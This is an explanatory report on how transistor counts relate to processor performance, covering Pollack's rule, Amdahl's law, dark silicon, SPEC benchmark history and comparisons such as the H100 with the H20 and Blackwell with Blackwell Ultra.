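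Improving branch prediction also brings diminishing returns. In many programs about one instruction in ten is a branch, a point where the program takes one of two paths depending on an earlier result. Modern cores guess the path and carry on, discarding the work if the guess was wrong. A predictor that is right 90% of the time avoids 90% of the possible delays. Designers can add tables that record each branch's recent history, but even a perfect predictor could remove only the remaining 10%.

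As a core is designed to handle more instructions at once, its circuits grow faster than the number of instructions. Each arithmetic unit has to send its result without delay to the inputs of every unit, including its own, so four units need 16 connections and eight need 64. The core also has to find instructions that don't depend on one another. In out-of-order execution, it looks ahead in the program and runs later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. To find twice as many independent instructions per cycle, it has to search a much longer stretch of the program and needs twice as many circuits to do so. Most programs don't contain enough independent instructions to make that search worthwhile. The number of instructions a core could handle per cycle grew during the 1990s and then levelled off at around four. González gives a range of two to eight for nearly all processors of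 2018.

Wires also limit the performance gained from smaller and more numerous transistors. Larger and more complex cores need a bigger share of their area for wiring, and signals in wires haven't sped up as much as transistors have.

Dennard scaling and Pollack's rule together explain why transistor count once tracked performance so well. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, multiplies the two effects. Each generation made the clock about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the transistor count let a core do about 1.41 times as much per cycle. Performance therefore rose by a factor of about 1.97, nearly doubling each time the count doubled. On a logarithmic scale, only about half of that gain came from having more transistors, and the rest came from their being smaller and faster.

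Without the faster clock, doubling the count every two years should raise one core's speed by 41% every two years. That is 19% a year, compared with 41% a year when clocks were also getting faster. González cites benchmark growth of 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22% a year after that. Both figures are somewhat higher than the theory predicts, but the theory leaves out design improvements that don't require more transistors.

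### Amdahl's law

From about 2005, processor makers used most of their new transistors to add cores. A second core helps a single program only if the program has work that can run in parallel. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, used this limit to argue that the industry should improve individual processors instead of combining many of them. Let f be the share of the original running time that goes to work which can run in parallel, and s the factor by which the parallel hardware speeds that work up:

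**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 97.5 seconds of that can run in parallel. On 256 cores, the parallel part takes 97.5 ÷ 256, or about 0.4 seconds. The serial part still takes 2.5 seconds, during which 255 cores are idle. The total is about 2.9 seconds, a speedup of about 35. Even an unlimited number of cores couldn't bring the time below 2.5 seconds, so the speedup can't exceed 40.

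On a chip with many cores, small changes in the serial share can greatly change the speedup. With 256 cores, the speedup is under 10 if the serial share is 10%, and 204 if it is 0.1%.

### Hill and Marty's model

A designer with a fixed number of transistors has to choose between a few large cores, which finish the serial part of a program faster, and many small ones, which finish the parallel part faster. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2008) combines Amdahl's law with Pollack's rule to find the best choice.

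They divide a chip's resources into n equal units, each enough for one basic core with a speed of 1. A designer can also combine r units into a larger core, which by Pollack's rule has a speed of √r. In a symmetric design all cores are the same size, so the chip has n ÷ r of them. One core does the serial work at a speed of √r. All of them share the parallel work, at a combined speed of (n ÷ r) × √r, or n ÷ √r. The speedup over a single basic core is therefore:

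**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ √r + f × √r ÷ n)**

For a chip of 256 units and a program that is 97.5% parallel, the formula gives these results.

| Cores | Units per core | Speed of one core | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 34.7 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 49.7 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 256 | 16 | 16.0 |

The optimum is about 39 cores of 6.6 units each, with a speedup of 51.2. That is only a fifth of 256, although the program is almost entirely parallel. At the optimum, the serial and parallel parts take equal time. Smaller cores would add more time to the serial part than they would save on the parallel part.

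The best symmetric speedup also has a simple formula of its own:

**best speedup = ½ × √(n ÷ (f × (1 − f)))**

The best speedup from a symmetric chip grows with the square root of the chip's resources, as long as the best core size lies between one unit and the whole chip. Pollack's rule gives the same relation for a single core. In Hill and Marty's results for a program that is 99% parallel, going from 256 units to 1,024 raises the best symmetric speedup from 80 to 161, so four times the resources give twice the speed.

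Other arrangements of the same 256 units do better. In an asymmetric design, one large core handles the serial work and then joins many small ones for the parallel work. With a core of 64 units and 192 basic cores, the serial part runs at a speed of 8 and the parallel part at 8 + 192 = 200. For the program that is 97.5% parallel, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.025 ÷ 8 + 0.975 ÷ 200) = 125. An ideal dynamic chip, which could merge all its units into one core for serial work and split them for parallel work, would reach 186. In this model, the speedup on this program therefore ranges from 16 to 186, depending only on how the designer arranges the same units.

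Nine years later, Hill and Marty reviewed the model in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2017) and found examples of each kind of design. Some phone chips combined large and small cores, and others put a few CPU cores beside hundreds of GPU cores. Intel's "Turbo" mode, which raises one core's clock rate when the others are idle, is a modest version of the dynamic chip. But core counts had grown more slowly than the model suggested. A MacBook Pro laptop had two cores in 2006 and four in 2017, when Moore's law would have allowed more than 80. Hill and Marty blamed this partly on the end of Dennard scaling and said they had underestimated its effects. Their model limits a chip's resources but doesn't separate area from power, and power had become the tighter limit.

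Another objection is that Hill and Marty, following Amdahl, assume the program stays the same size. People with a faster computer often run a larger problem, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, and the parallel part usually grows more than the serial part. Sun and Chen (2010) raised this objection and were much more optimistic than Hill and Marty about chips with many cores. Suppose a user enlarges a problem to fill a machine with 256 basic cores, and the serial part then takes 2.5% of the running time. One basic core would need 0.025 + 0.975 × 256, or about 250 times as long, for the same enlarged problem. Both calculations are correct, but Amdahl's applies when someone wants today's job done sooner, and Sun and Chen's when someone wants to do a bigger job in the same time.

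### Dark silicon

By the late 2000s, engineers expected chips to have more transistors than they could power at once. Mike Muller, chief technology officer of the processor designer ARM, warned of this problem (Merritt, 2009, *ARM CTO*). He expected an 11 nm process to deliver 16 times as many transistors by about 2020, running 2.4 times as fast, with each using a third as much energy. Running them all at that speed would take about 13 times as much power. Muller called the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon".

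In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) modelled five process generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm, and asked whether performance could double with each one, for a total gain of 32 times. They gave the cores on each chip a fixed area of 111 mm² and a fixed power of 125 watts, which matched a four-core Intel processor of 2008.

One of the model's three parts describes how transistors will improve, based on two forecasts. In the industry's official roadmap, the ITRS, clock rates rise by 31% and power per transistor falls by 35% per generation. In a more conservative forecast by Shekhar Borkar of Intel, the figures are 6% and 23%.

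The researchers plotted 20 Intel and AMD processors on the 45 nm node and fitted curves through the most efficient ones. On those curves, doubling a core's benchmark score from 20 to 40 takes 2.3 times the area and 3.1 times the power. Earlier models assumed that power rises in proportion to the transistor count, so they underestimated how much power large cores need.

The last part applies Amdahl's law, with allowances for caches and memory, to 12 programs from PARSEC, a set of highly parallel benchmarks. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each program can run in parallel. For each program and generation, the researchers searched for the fastest design, adding cores until the design reached its area or power limit or the program stopped getting faster. They counted any leftover area as dark.

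As transistors shrink, power can replace area as the limit on how many cores a chip can run. At 45 nm, one Intel core took up 22.3 mm² and used 15.6 watts, so a chip had area for 5 such cores and power for 8. At 8 nm, under the ITRS forecast, the same core would take up 0.71 mm² and use 1.88 watts. The chip would then have area for 156 cores but power for only 67, so more than half the area would be dark.

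| | ITRS forecast | Conservative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate of this core at 8 nm | 11.8 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Average gain over five generations, best designs | 7.9 × | 3.7 × |
| Target of doubling each generation | 32 × | 32 × |

Under the ITRS forecast, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected 21% of the core area to be dark at 22 nm and more than 50% at 8 nm. But power wasn't the main reason for the shortfall in speed. When their 2013 article reran the 8 nm case with a nearly unlimited power budget, 8 of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times faster. With the normal power budget but 99% of the work done in parallel, most programs ran only about 15 times faster. The fastest design overall had 442 cores, but 35 cores were enough for 90% of its speed.

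The predictions based on ITRS projections proved too optimistic. No ordinary processor runs at close to 11.8 GHz, and the researchers had noted a consensus that such efficient cores were unlikely. The conservative clock rate was much more accurate. The slow growth in core counts that Hill and Marty described in 2017 also fits the model's finding that extra cores soon stop helping ordinary programs.

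Large areas of permanently dark silicon did not appear, and several researchers had doubted that they would. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011), published in the same year as the original paper, argued that switching cores off was a poor way to stay within a power limit. *New Trends in Dark Silicon* (Henkel, Khdr and colleagues) later made less pessimistic predictions, which took into account transistors with vertical fins and the option of running cores at lower voltages and clock rates.

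Slowing all of a chip's cores can be better than switching some of them off. In the power equation, power falls with roughly the cube of the clock rate if voltage and clock rate fall together. A chip with only enough power to run half its cores at full speed could therefore run all of them at about 79% of full speed, because 0.79³ is about one half. Together, the slower cores would do nearly 60% more parallel work. The benefit shrinks as the voltage nears its lower limit. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had partly allowed for this option, since their search could choose slower and more efficient cores.

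Designers also filled the area with circuits that use little power or run only sometimes. One example is cache, because only a small part of it is active in any cycle. Another is accelerators, circuits built for one kind of task, such as decoding video. Dangi, Bandara and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Hardware Specialization*, describe chips with several tens of accelerators that get power only when a program needs them. Such a chip uses more area to save energy. Neuman, Plancher and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design*, write that the dark-silicon era became a prosperous period for specialised hardware.

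Dark silicon in this looser sense is now normal, and it weakens the link between transistor count and performance. A video decoder adds to a phone chip's transistor count and makes video playback far more efficient, but it doesn't speed up a spreadsheet.

### Why matrix multiplication escapes much of the limit

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces about 17 million numbers. Each takes 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions, for a total of about 137 billion operations. No result depends on any other, so the serial share in Amdahl's law is close to zero, and a chip with a thousand times as many arithmetic units can, in principle, finish nearly a thousand times faster.

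Pollack's rule also applies much less to matrix multiplication. The order of operations is fixed in advance, so the chip doesn't need to predict branches or search for independent instructions. Designers can leave out the circuits that give diminishing returns in a CPU core and fill the available area with copies of a simple arithmetic unit, so doubling the transistors roughly doubles the number of units. Ceze, Hill and Wenisch (2016) noted in *Arch2030* that the core calculations of machine learning have this regular structure and tolerate lower precision, which makes them well suited to specialised hardware.

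In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han attribute most of the speed of accelerators to parallelism, and their efficiency to specialisation. Their accelerator for assembling DNA sequences is up to 15,000 times as fast as a CPU. Because a change in design can produce gains of that size, transistor count is a poor guide to how an accelerator's performance compares with a CPU's. It is a better guide for two accelerators of the same type, because both already have the design advantage.

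Few tasks suit parallel hardware as well as matrix multiplication. Zhang points out that operations on vectors and matrices can in theory speed up in proportion to the number of cores, though this is hard to achieve in practice. Most problems can't speed up that much even in theory. Sorting a list is one example, because a parallel sort has to merge partial results in stages. Highly parallel chips also gain less on programs that don't suit them. In the model of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, GPU-like chips with many simple cores sped up the PARSEC programs only 2.7 times under the ITRS forecast, compared with 7.9 times for CPU-like chips. The model didn't include the specialised arithmetic units that AI chips now rely on, so it offers little evidence of how those chips would perform on matrix work.

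In theory, the peak performance of chips that mainly multiply matrices should therefore grow roughly in proportion to transistor count, as long as the number format, the clock rate and the share of the chip used for arithmetic stay the same. Rubin's gain over Blackwell in FP32 vector arithmetic fits this prediction. The prediction applies only to peak performance, because the arithmetic units sit idle whenever memory can't supply data fast enough.

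Power limits even perfectly parallel work. An analysis published by SIGARCH, a professional association for computer architects, attributes much of the progress in graphics chips to higher transistor counts but predicts that dark silicon will eventually restrict these chips, as it did CPUs. If voltage stays constant and capacitance per transistor falls by 30% in a generation, a chip with twice the arithmetic units can do only about 1.4 times as much work on the same power. Doubling the work requires more power or another way to reduce the energy per operation, such as using numbers with fewer bits.

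In *CMOS 2.0*, Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025) propose chips made of several thin, stacked layers of transistors, each designed for one function such as logic or memory. Adding layers would let the transistor count per unit of area keep rising after transistors stop shrinking, but it would also produce more heat under the same surface. The researchers warn that the resulting thermal and power problems could limit how far stacking can go.

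## Benchmark records of general-purpose processors since 1985

From the mid-1980s to about 2003, the speed of a single processor core grew slightly faster than transistor counts. Since then it has grown much more slowly, although the combined throughput of all the cores on a chip has come closer to matching the growth in transistor counts.

Most of the evidence comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation founded in 1988. Its CPU benchmarks are sets of real programs, such as compilers, chess engines and weather models. SPEC divides each program's time on a reference machine by its time on the computer under test, so a computer that needs a tenth of the time scores 10. The overall score is the geometric mean of the individual scores (for n scores, the nth root of their product). SPEC publishes separate results for integer programs, which work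 mostly with whole numbers and text, and for floating-point programs.

### The CPU DB study

Processors of different ages differ in both design and manufacturing process. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) at Stanford University tried to separate the two. They collected the specifications and test scores of 790 processors that 17 manufacturers sold over 40 years.

The researchers first converted all the scores to the scale of SPEC's 2006 benchmark. Many of the older processors had scores only on earlier versions, or only a figure in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). To convert between two versions, they found computers with scores on both and took the geometric mean of the ratios between the two scores.

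They then estimated how fast each old design would run on a newer process. They measured a process's speed by the delay of one inverter driving four identical inverters. If that delay was ten times shorter on the newer process, they assumed the old design's clock could run ten times as fast. Main memory has sped up far less than logic, so a faster clock alone would leave the processor waiting for data more of the time. The researchers therefore quadrupled the cache for each doubling of the clock rate, and included the extra cache in the design's area and energy use. They ignored wire delays, which they called a slightly optimistic assumption.

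After this adjustment, better design and software had made processors about 100 times as fast as the 80386. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that a clock that only kept pace with gate speed would have reached about 500 MHz by 2012, 31 times the 80386's 16 MHz. Multiplying this 31-fold gain from faster gates by 100 gives a total gain of roughly 3,000 times.

Transistor counts rose by a factor of 16,000 in the 25 years after the 80386, according to the study. The area of a minimum-sized transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, which explains most of the increase but not all of it. Dies also grew, to as much as 296 mm² for Intel's Core i7, and designers packed transistors more tightly. The average transistor's area, measured relative to the smallest feature a process could print, fell by three quarters between 1985 and 2005 because of additional wiring layers and larger, denser caches.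 This relative area then roughly doubled, and the researchers suspected that the causes were stricter layout rules, more robust circuits and a smaller share of cache.

A 16,000-fold increase implies a chip of about 4.4 billion transistors, which only the largest processors of the time could have approached. Intel's Core i7 of 2010 had 1.17 billion, about 4,300 times as many as the 80386. Performance rose 3,000-fold, so performance per transistor fell by about 80% based on the larger count, or about 30% based on the Core i7's.

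The researchers used Pollack's square-root rule to check their adjusted scores. Performance grew as the 0.46th power of core area and the 0.37th power of transistor count, which they called close agreement with the rule. That is fair for area, where a doubling raised performance by 38% instead of the predicted 41%, but less so for transistor count, where a doubling raised it by only 29%. Over a thousandfold increase in transistors, an exponent of 0.37 gives a 13-fold gain in performance, while the square root gives a 32-fold gain.

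The extra transistors also consumed energy. The original Pentium used substantially less energy per operation than later designs, even after the researchers allowed for the large cache it would need on a modern process. The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

### Power and clock speed

Danowitz and colleagues also compared the growth in power with what the power equation predicts. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold. That fits 256 times as many transistors into the same area, each with a sixteenth of the capacitance, so capacitance per unit of area rises by a factor of 16. The clock rate rose by a factor of 200 and the voltage fell by a factor of about 4. Power per unit of area should therefore have grown by:

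**16 × 200 ÷ 4² = 200 times**

The observed increase was 32-fold. The researchers credited the difference to better circuits and designs, including clock gating. They also compared the power of whole processors with that of a scaled-up 80386 and found savings of about eightfold, which had stopped growing by 2012.

Clock speeds rose much more than gate speeds because designers divided the work on each instruction into more stages. This arrangement, called a pipeline, works like an assembly line. Shorter stages contain less logic, so the clock can tick faster. The 80386 had a two-stage pipeline, and one version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages.

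*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of the latest edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, gives the clock rates of the fastest processors since 1978. The rate grew by less than 15% a year until 1986, reaching 16.7 MHz. It then grew by almost 40% a year, passing 150 MHz in 1992 and 1 GHz in 2000 and reaching 3.2 GHz in 2003. In 2022 the normal clock rate was still 3.2 GHz. Processors can now exceed their normal rate for short periods, up to 5.1 GHz in 2022. This limit rose by only about 2% a year from 2011.

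Gates kept getting faster after 2003. Designers used the improvement to do more work in each pipeline stage, because very short stages waste energy. A constant clock rate therefore doesn't mean that transistors stopped improving.

### Growth rates since 1986

Hennessy and Patterson report that the integer performance of the fastest processors on SPEC's tests grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. Clock rates grew by almost 40% a year over the same period, so more work per cycle and better compilers contributed only about 9% a year.

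The table sets the growth in performance against transistor counts that double every two years.

| Period | Performance growth per year | Total growth in performance | Growth in transistor count | Change in performance per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1,230 × | 360 × | 3.4 × |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 5.2 × | 16 × | 0.33 × |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 1.6 × | 4 × | under 0.4 × |
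| 2015–2022 | 9% | 1.8 × | 11 × | 0.16 × |

The trends in transistor count and benchmark performance diverged in about 2003. The National Research Council, using an earlier version of SPEC's tests, dates the change to "2004 or so". Performance per transistor more than tripled from 1986 to 2003, returned to its 1986 level by about 2012, and fell to about a fourteenth of that level by 2022.

Hennessy and Patterson attribute the 2003 slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling and a shortage of independent instructions, the 2011 slowdown partly to Amdahl's law, and the 2015 slowdown to the slowing of Moore's law.

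That last explanation depends on which chips one counts. The textbook compares Intel's 1.17 billion transistors in 2010 with the 20 billion in Apple's M2 of 2022, a chip for personal computers. The count grew 27% a year, well below the 41% needed to double every two years, whereas large server packages such as Vera have stayed close to the old trend. Performance grew more slowly than even the smaller chips' counts. By the textbook's growth rates, it rose about 3.5-fold from 2010 to 2022, while the count rose 17-fold. Part of the gap arises because the M2's count includes a GPU, which adds nothing to these scores.

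In their textbook, Hennessy and Patterson estimate that better technology alone would have raised performance by 35% a year, and that by 2003 design had made processors 7.5 times as fast as technology alone would have. The Stanford study by Danowitz and colleagues found a hundredfold gain from design and software, but it covers more years and counts only faster gates as technology, while the textbook's 35% includes improved circuit design.

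### One core and the whole chip

The growth rates above describe how quickly a processor finishes one program. Chips with many cores do better on throughput. Prather (2024), in *KHARMA*, fitted trends to CPU scores on PassMark, a general benchmark. Since 2008 single-core scores have grown by about 9% a year and whole-chip scores by about 32%. At those rates, one core becomes 2.3 times as fast in ten years and a whole chip 16 times as fast, while a transistor count that doubles every two years rises 32-fold.

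Server processors have come closer to Moore's law. AMD's 2026 generation of EPYC processors has 18 times the throughput of the first generation, from 2017, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, which works out to a doubling every 2.2 years. The figure compares the largest chip of each generation and comes from the 2026 launch, so it probably shows AMD's progress in a favourable light.

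SPEC (2026) released its current benchmark, SPEC CPU 2026, in May of that year. Its 52 tests measure speed and throughput separately. The tester runs many copies of each program at once to measure throughput, and one copy, which may spread its work over many cores, to measure speed. SPEC made the speed tests more parallel in this version, so they no longer measure how fast a single core is. The best measure of that is now a throughput test with only one copy.

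| Processor | Cores | Integer throughput, one copy | Integer throughput, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere eMAG (SPEC's reference machine, 2019) | 32 | 1.00 | 25.3 |
| Nvidia GB10 | 20 | 5.97 | 66.6 |
| AmpereOne M | 192 | – | 429 |
| AMD EPYC 9965, two chips | 384 | – | 1,270 |

All these scores come from SPEC. The GB10 has ten large Arm cores and ten smaller ones, and one large core is about six times as fast as a core of the reference machine. The reference machine's cores must have been well behind the fastest of their time, because at 9% a year cores would have become only about 80% faster in seven years.

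The chip with the fastest core is not always the fastest when all cores are in use. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* reports an unofficial test of three small computers. The GB10 had the fastest core in both integer and floating-point work, but with every core busy, a 16-core AMD processor beat both the GB10 and a 24-core Intel chip. The AMD processor had only large cores, while the other two chips had mixed core sizes. Floating-point throughput grew less than integer throughput as more cores were used, probably because the cores compete for cache and memory.

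Adding a second chip provides a simple test, because it doubles the number of transistors without changing the design. In results from the server maker Supermicro, one EPYC 9965 scored 498 on floating-point throughput and two scored 999, about double. On the floating-point speed tests, the second chip raised the score by 33%, from 13.3 to 17.7. On the integer speed tests, in results that SPEC published for the server maker ASUS, the gain was only 13%, from 7.47 to 8.46.

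Some programs gain much more from many cores than others. Two older EPYC 9754 chips, with 256 cores between them, scored 5.58 for integer speed in a result from SPEC. They ran a compiler test 26 times as fast as the 32-core reference machine did, but ran a program that searches for solutions to scheduling-type problems only 1.8 times as fast.

### From the 80386 to a 2026 processor

Hennessy and Patterson give the 80386 a peak of 6 million instructions per second at 16 MHz, or one instruction every 2.7 cycles. AMD's 256-core EPYC 9996 is a suitable modern counterpart. Its normal clock rate is 2.55 GHz, and it can reach 4.1 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware.

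The textbook's peak figure for a 2021 Intel server chip works out to four instructions per core per cycle. Assuming the same rate for the EPYC gives these peak rates.

| | 80386 | One EPYC 9996 core | Whole EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 16 MHz | 4.1 GHz | 2.55 GHz |
| Instructions per cycle | 0.375 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Millions of instructions per second | 6 | 16,400 | 2.6 million |
| Relative to the 80386 | 1 | 2,700 × | 435,000 × |

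The single core's gain comes from a clock 256 times as fast and about 11 times as many instructions per cycle. If the core can complete eight instructions per cycle, as some recent designs can, both totals double. The whole chip uses up to 600 watts, about 300 times the 80386's 2 watts.

These are only peak rates, which the National Research Council describes as a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". Benchmark scores suggest a larger gain for one core. The Stanford study implies a 3,000-fold improvement, and further growth of 9% a year until 2026 brings the total to roughly 10,000-fold. Many modern instructions do more work than the 80386's because they handle longer numbers or several numbers at once. Compilers have also improved.

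If all 256 cores achieved that 10,000-fold gain, adjusted for their lower clock rate, the whole chip would have about 1.6 million times the 80386's throughput. The true figure is lower because the cores slow one another down. Vera, another large server processor of 2026, has 825,000 times as many transistors as the 80386. If the EPYC has a similar number, its throughput per transistor is between half and twice that of the 80386, but the speed of one core has grown only about a hundredth as much as the transistor count.

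The transistor count has therefore been a reasonable long-run guide to how general-purpose processors perform on parallel work. The estimate is too rough for a more precise claim, and an error of a factor of two is large when comparing chips of the same generation.

The time a single simple instruction takes has improved least. In Hennessy and Patterson's figures, it fell 63-fold, from 313 nanoseconds on the 80386 to 5 nanoseconds on an eight-core Intel chip from 2021. Peak instructions per second rose about 15,000-fold between the same two chips.

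### Weaknesses of the records

No single benchmark covers the whole period. SPEC issued six versions between 1989 and 2017, and historians have to link them using computers that have scores on two versions. An error in one link carries over to every later score. If five links were each 10% too high, the total would be 61% too high. Spread over 40 years, that adds only about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. This matters little when performance grows by 52% a year, but more when it grows by 9%, because a 10% error in one link is then as large as a year's growth.

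SPEC says that no formula converts scores from its 2017 benchmark to the 2026 one, and expects the correlation between them to be "far from perfect". The two versions use different programs, so a processor may suit one set better than the other.

Many scores that appear to measure one core also reflect work done by other cores. Compilers can automatically divide a program's loops among several cores, and the fastest integer results since 2007 have used this feature. Hennessy and Patterson warn that it makes the speed of a single core harder to judge. Their growth rates imply a gain of about 5.4 times between 2008 and 2022, while Prather's single-core trend gives 3.2 times for the same years. Automatic parallelisation would produce a gap in this direction, though differences between the two benchmarks could explain some of it. Single-core growth may therefore have slowed even more sharply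 after 2003 than the SPEC record suggests.

Compilers can also raise a score without using more cores. Libquantum, a program in SPEC's 2006 integer suite that simulates a quantum computer, spends most of its time in one small loop. Danowitz and colleagues found that its score on one generation of Intel processors rose 18-fold as compilers improved, with no change to the hardware. The suite had 12 programs, so this one improvement raised the overall score by 27% (18^(1/12) ≈ 1.27). At 9% a year from hardware and software together, the same gain would take almost three years.

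Someone who runs Libquantum does get results 18 times sooner, but that speedup isn't evidence about transistors. Computer makers run most of the published tests themselves, on systems they have tuned for those tests, and the programs that respond best to tuning aren't necessarily typical of other software. The National Research Council treats SPEC scores as "rough approximations" of absolute performance for this kind of record, though it considers them much better than peak rates.

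Scores also depend on the rest of the computer. Servers from three makers, each with a single EPYC 9965, scored 448, 498 and 524 for floating-point throughput. Dell published integer throughput scores of 445 and 640 for the same model of server with two Intel Xeon 6787P chips. The lower score came from a run that also measured energy use, which suggests that Dell set up the two systems differently. The higher score is 44% above the lower one, a larger difference than four years of growth at the recent rate would produce.

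## Comparisons of processors with equal transistor counts

Transistor count does not determine performance, since two processors with equal counts can differ widely in speed at the same task. Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra both have 208 billion transistors, but Blackwell is 29 times as fast in FP64 arithmetic, while Blackwell Ultra is 1.5 times as fast in NVFP4.

Comparisons at equal counts come close to controlled experiments, although memory, power or the year of release often differs too.

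### Early Intel processors

In 1988 Intel released a cheaper version of the 80386, the 386 SX, and renamed the original the 386 DX. The two had the same core and about the same number of transistors. But the bus, the set of wires that carries data between the processor and memory, was 16 bits wide on the SX instead of 32. The original could already work with 16-bit equipment, so Intel had little to redesign. The narrower bus needed fewer pins, which let Intel use a one-dollar plastic package and sell the SX for $219, at least $100 less than the DX.

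The 386SX needed two transfers to move a 32-bit number, where the 386DX needed one. If a program spends a fraction b of its time on the DX waiting for 32-bit transfers, it takes 1 + b times as long on an SX with the same clock rate. A program that waits a quarter of the time takes 25% longer, and one that only moves 32-bit numbers takes twice as long. Programs written for earlier 16-bit processors lost less speed, although the SX also had to fetch instructions over its narrower bus.

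The 486 SX was a cheaper version of the 80486 in which Intel disabled the floating-point unit but left its transistors on the chip. At the same clock rate, it ran programs that used only whole numbers as fast as the full 486 did, but programs that used fractional numbers had to do that arithmetic in software, with many instructions for each operation.

Even chips of the same design could differ in what software they could run reliably. A layout flaw made 32-bit multiplication unreliable in some early 80386s. Intel tested its chips and sold the faulty ones for use with 16-bit software only.

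The 386 SL of 1990, by contrast, had a different count but much the same core. The chip had 855,000 transistors, about three times as many as the DX, but the 386 core took up only a quarter of the die. Intel used the rest for circuits that laptop makers would otherwise have needed as separate chips, including controllers for main memory, an external cache and expansion cards.

If Intel had used all those transistors for a larger core, Pollack's rule would predict a performance gain of about 76% (√3.1 ≈ 1.76). Instead, the SL's core did about the same work per clock cycle as the DX's. The cache controller could speed up programs, but only in a laptop with cache chips, whose transistors were not included in the SL's count. The SL's main benefits were lower power use and a smaller computer. The laptop's total transistor count may have changed very little, because much of the processor's increase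 came from circuits moved from other chips.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US limits on chip exports. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) describes it as a cut-down version of the H100, the company's main Hopper GPU. The H20 therefore presumably has the same 80 billion transistors, many of them switched off or restricted. TweakTown's figures also imply that the two dies are the same size, because the chips differ by the same factor in speed per unit of die area as they do in speed.

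| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| FP32 vector peak, teraFLOP/s | 67 | 44 | 0.66 |
| FP16 matrix peak (dense), teraFLOP/s | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |
| FP64 vector peak, teraFLOP/s | 34 | 1 | 0.03 |

The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in FP16 matrix arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100, which would make it 13 times as fast, but that figure is for sparse matrices and the H20's is for dense ones. According to Tom's Hardware, the A30 is also faster than the H20 in both FP16 and FP64. The A30 is a lower-end GPU from the previous generation, and the largest die of that generation has 54 billion transistors.

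The H20 has 41% fewer active cores than the top H100 configuration, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That roughly accounts for the drop in FP32 speed. The loss of cores alone would leave matrix arithmetic at 59% of the H100's speed, but the H20 reaches only 15%. Nvidia must therefore have limited the remaining Tensor Cores to about a quarter of their normal rate.

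The H20's performance relative to the H100 depends on the task. It scored 28% below the H100 in one synthetic test reported by Wccftech. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that it would be more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running large language models. The estimate predates mass production, but it is close to the H20's 19% advantage in bandwidth.

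A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read the whole model from memory for each token. A model with 35 billion parameters in FP16 takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H100 needs at least 21 milliseconds to read and the H20 at least 17.5. The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on either GPU, so the H20 is faster.

The model must process the user's prompt before generating an answer, and it can work on all the prompt's tokens at once. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 4,000-token prompt needs 280 trillion operations. At peak speed, that takes 0.28 seconds on the H100 and 1.9 seconds on the H20. The H20 makes up for that delay only if the answer is longer than about 470 tokens.

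Nvidia deliberately slowed the H20's arithmetic, so differences this large aren't typical of chips that share a die, but chipmakers often sell one die as several products.

### Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra

Blackwell Ultra is a revision of Blackwell with different circuits but the same number of transistors. TSMC makes both on the same process, and both have the same two-die layout. In the table, the figures for FP64 and INT8 (a format for 8-bit whole numbers) come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), and the others come from Nvidia.

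| | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 208 billion | 1.00 |
| NVFP4 dense peak, petaFLOP/s | 10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| FP8 dense peak, petaFLOP/s | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Exponentials, trillion per second | 5 | 10.7 | 2.14 |
| INT8 peak, thousand trillion operations per second | 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.07 |
| FP64 peak, teraFLOP/s | 40 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Memory, GB | 192 | 288 | 1.50 |
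| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Maximum power, watts | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1.17 |

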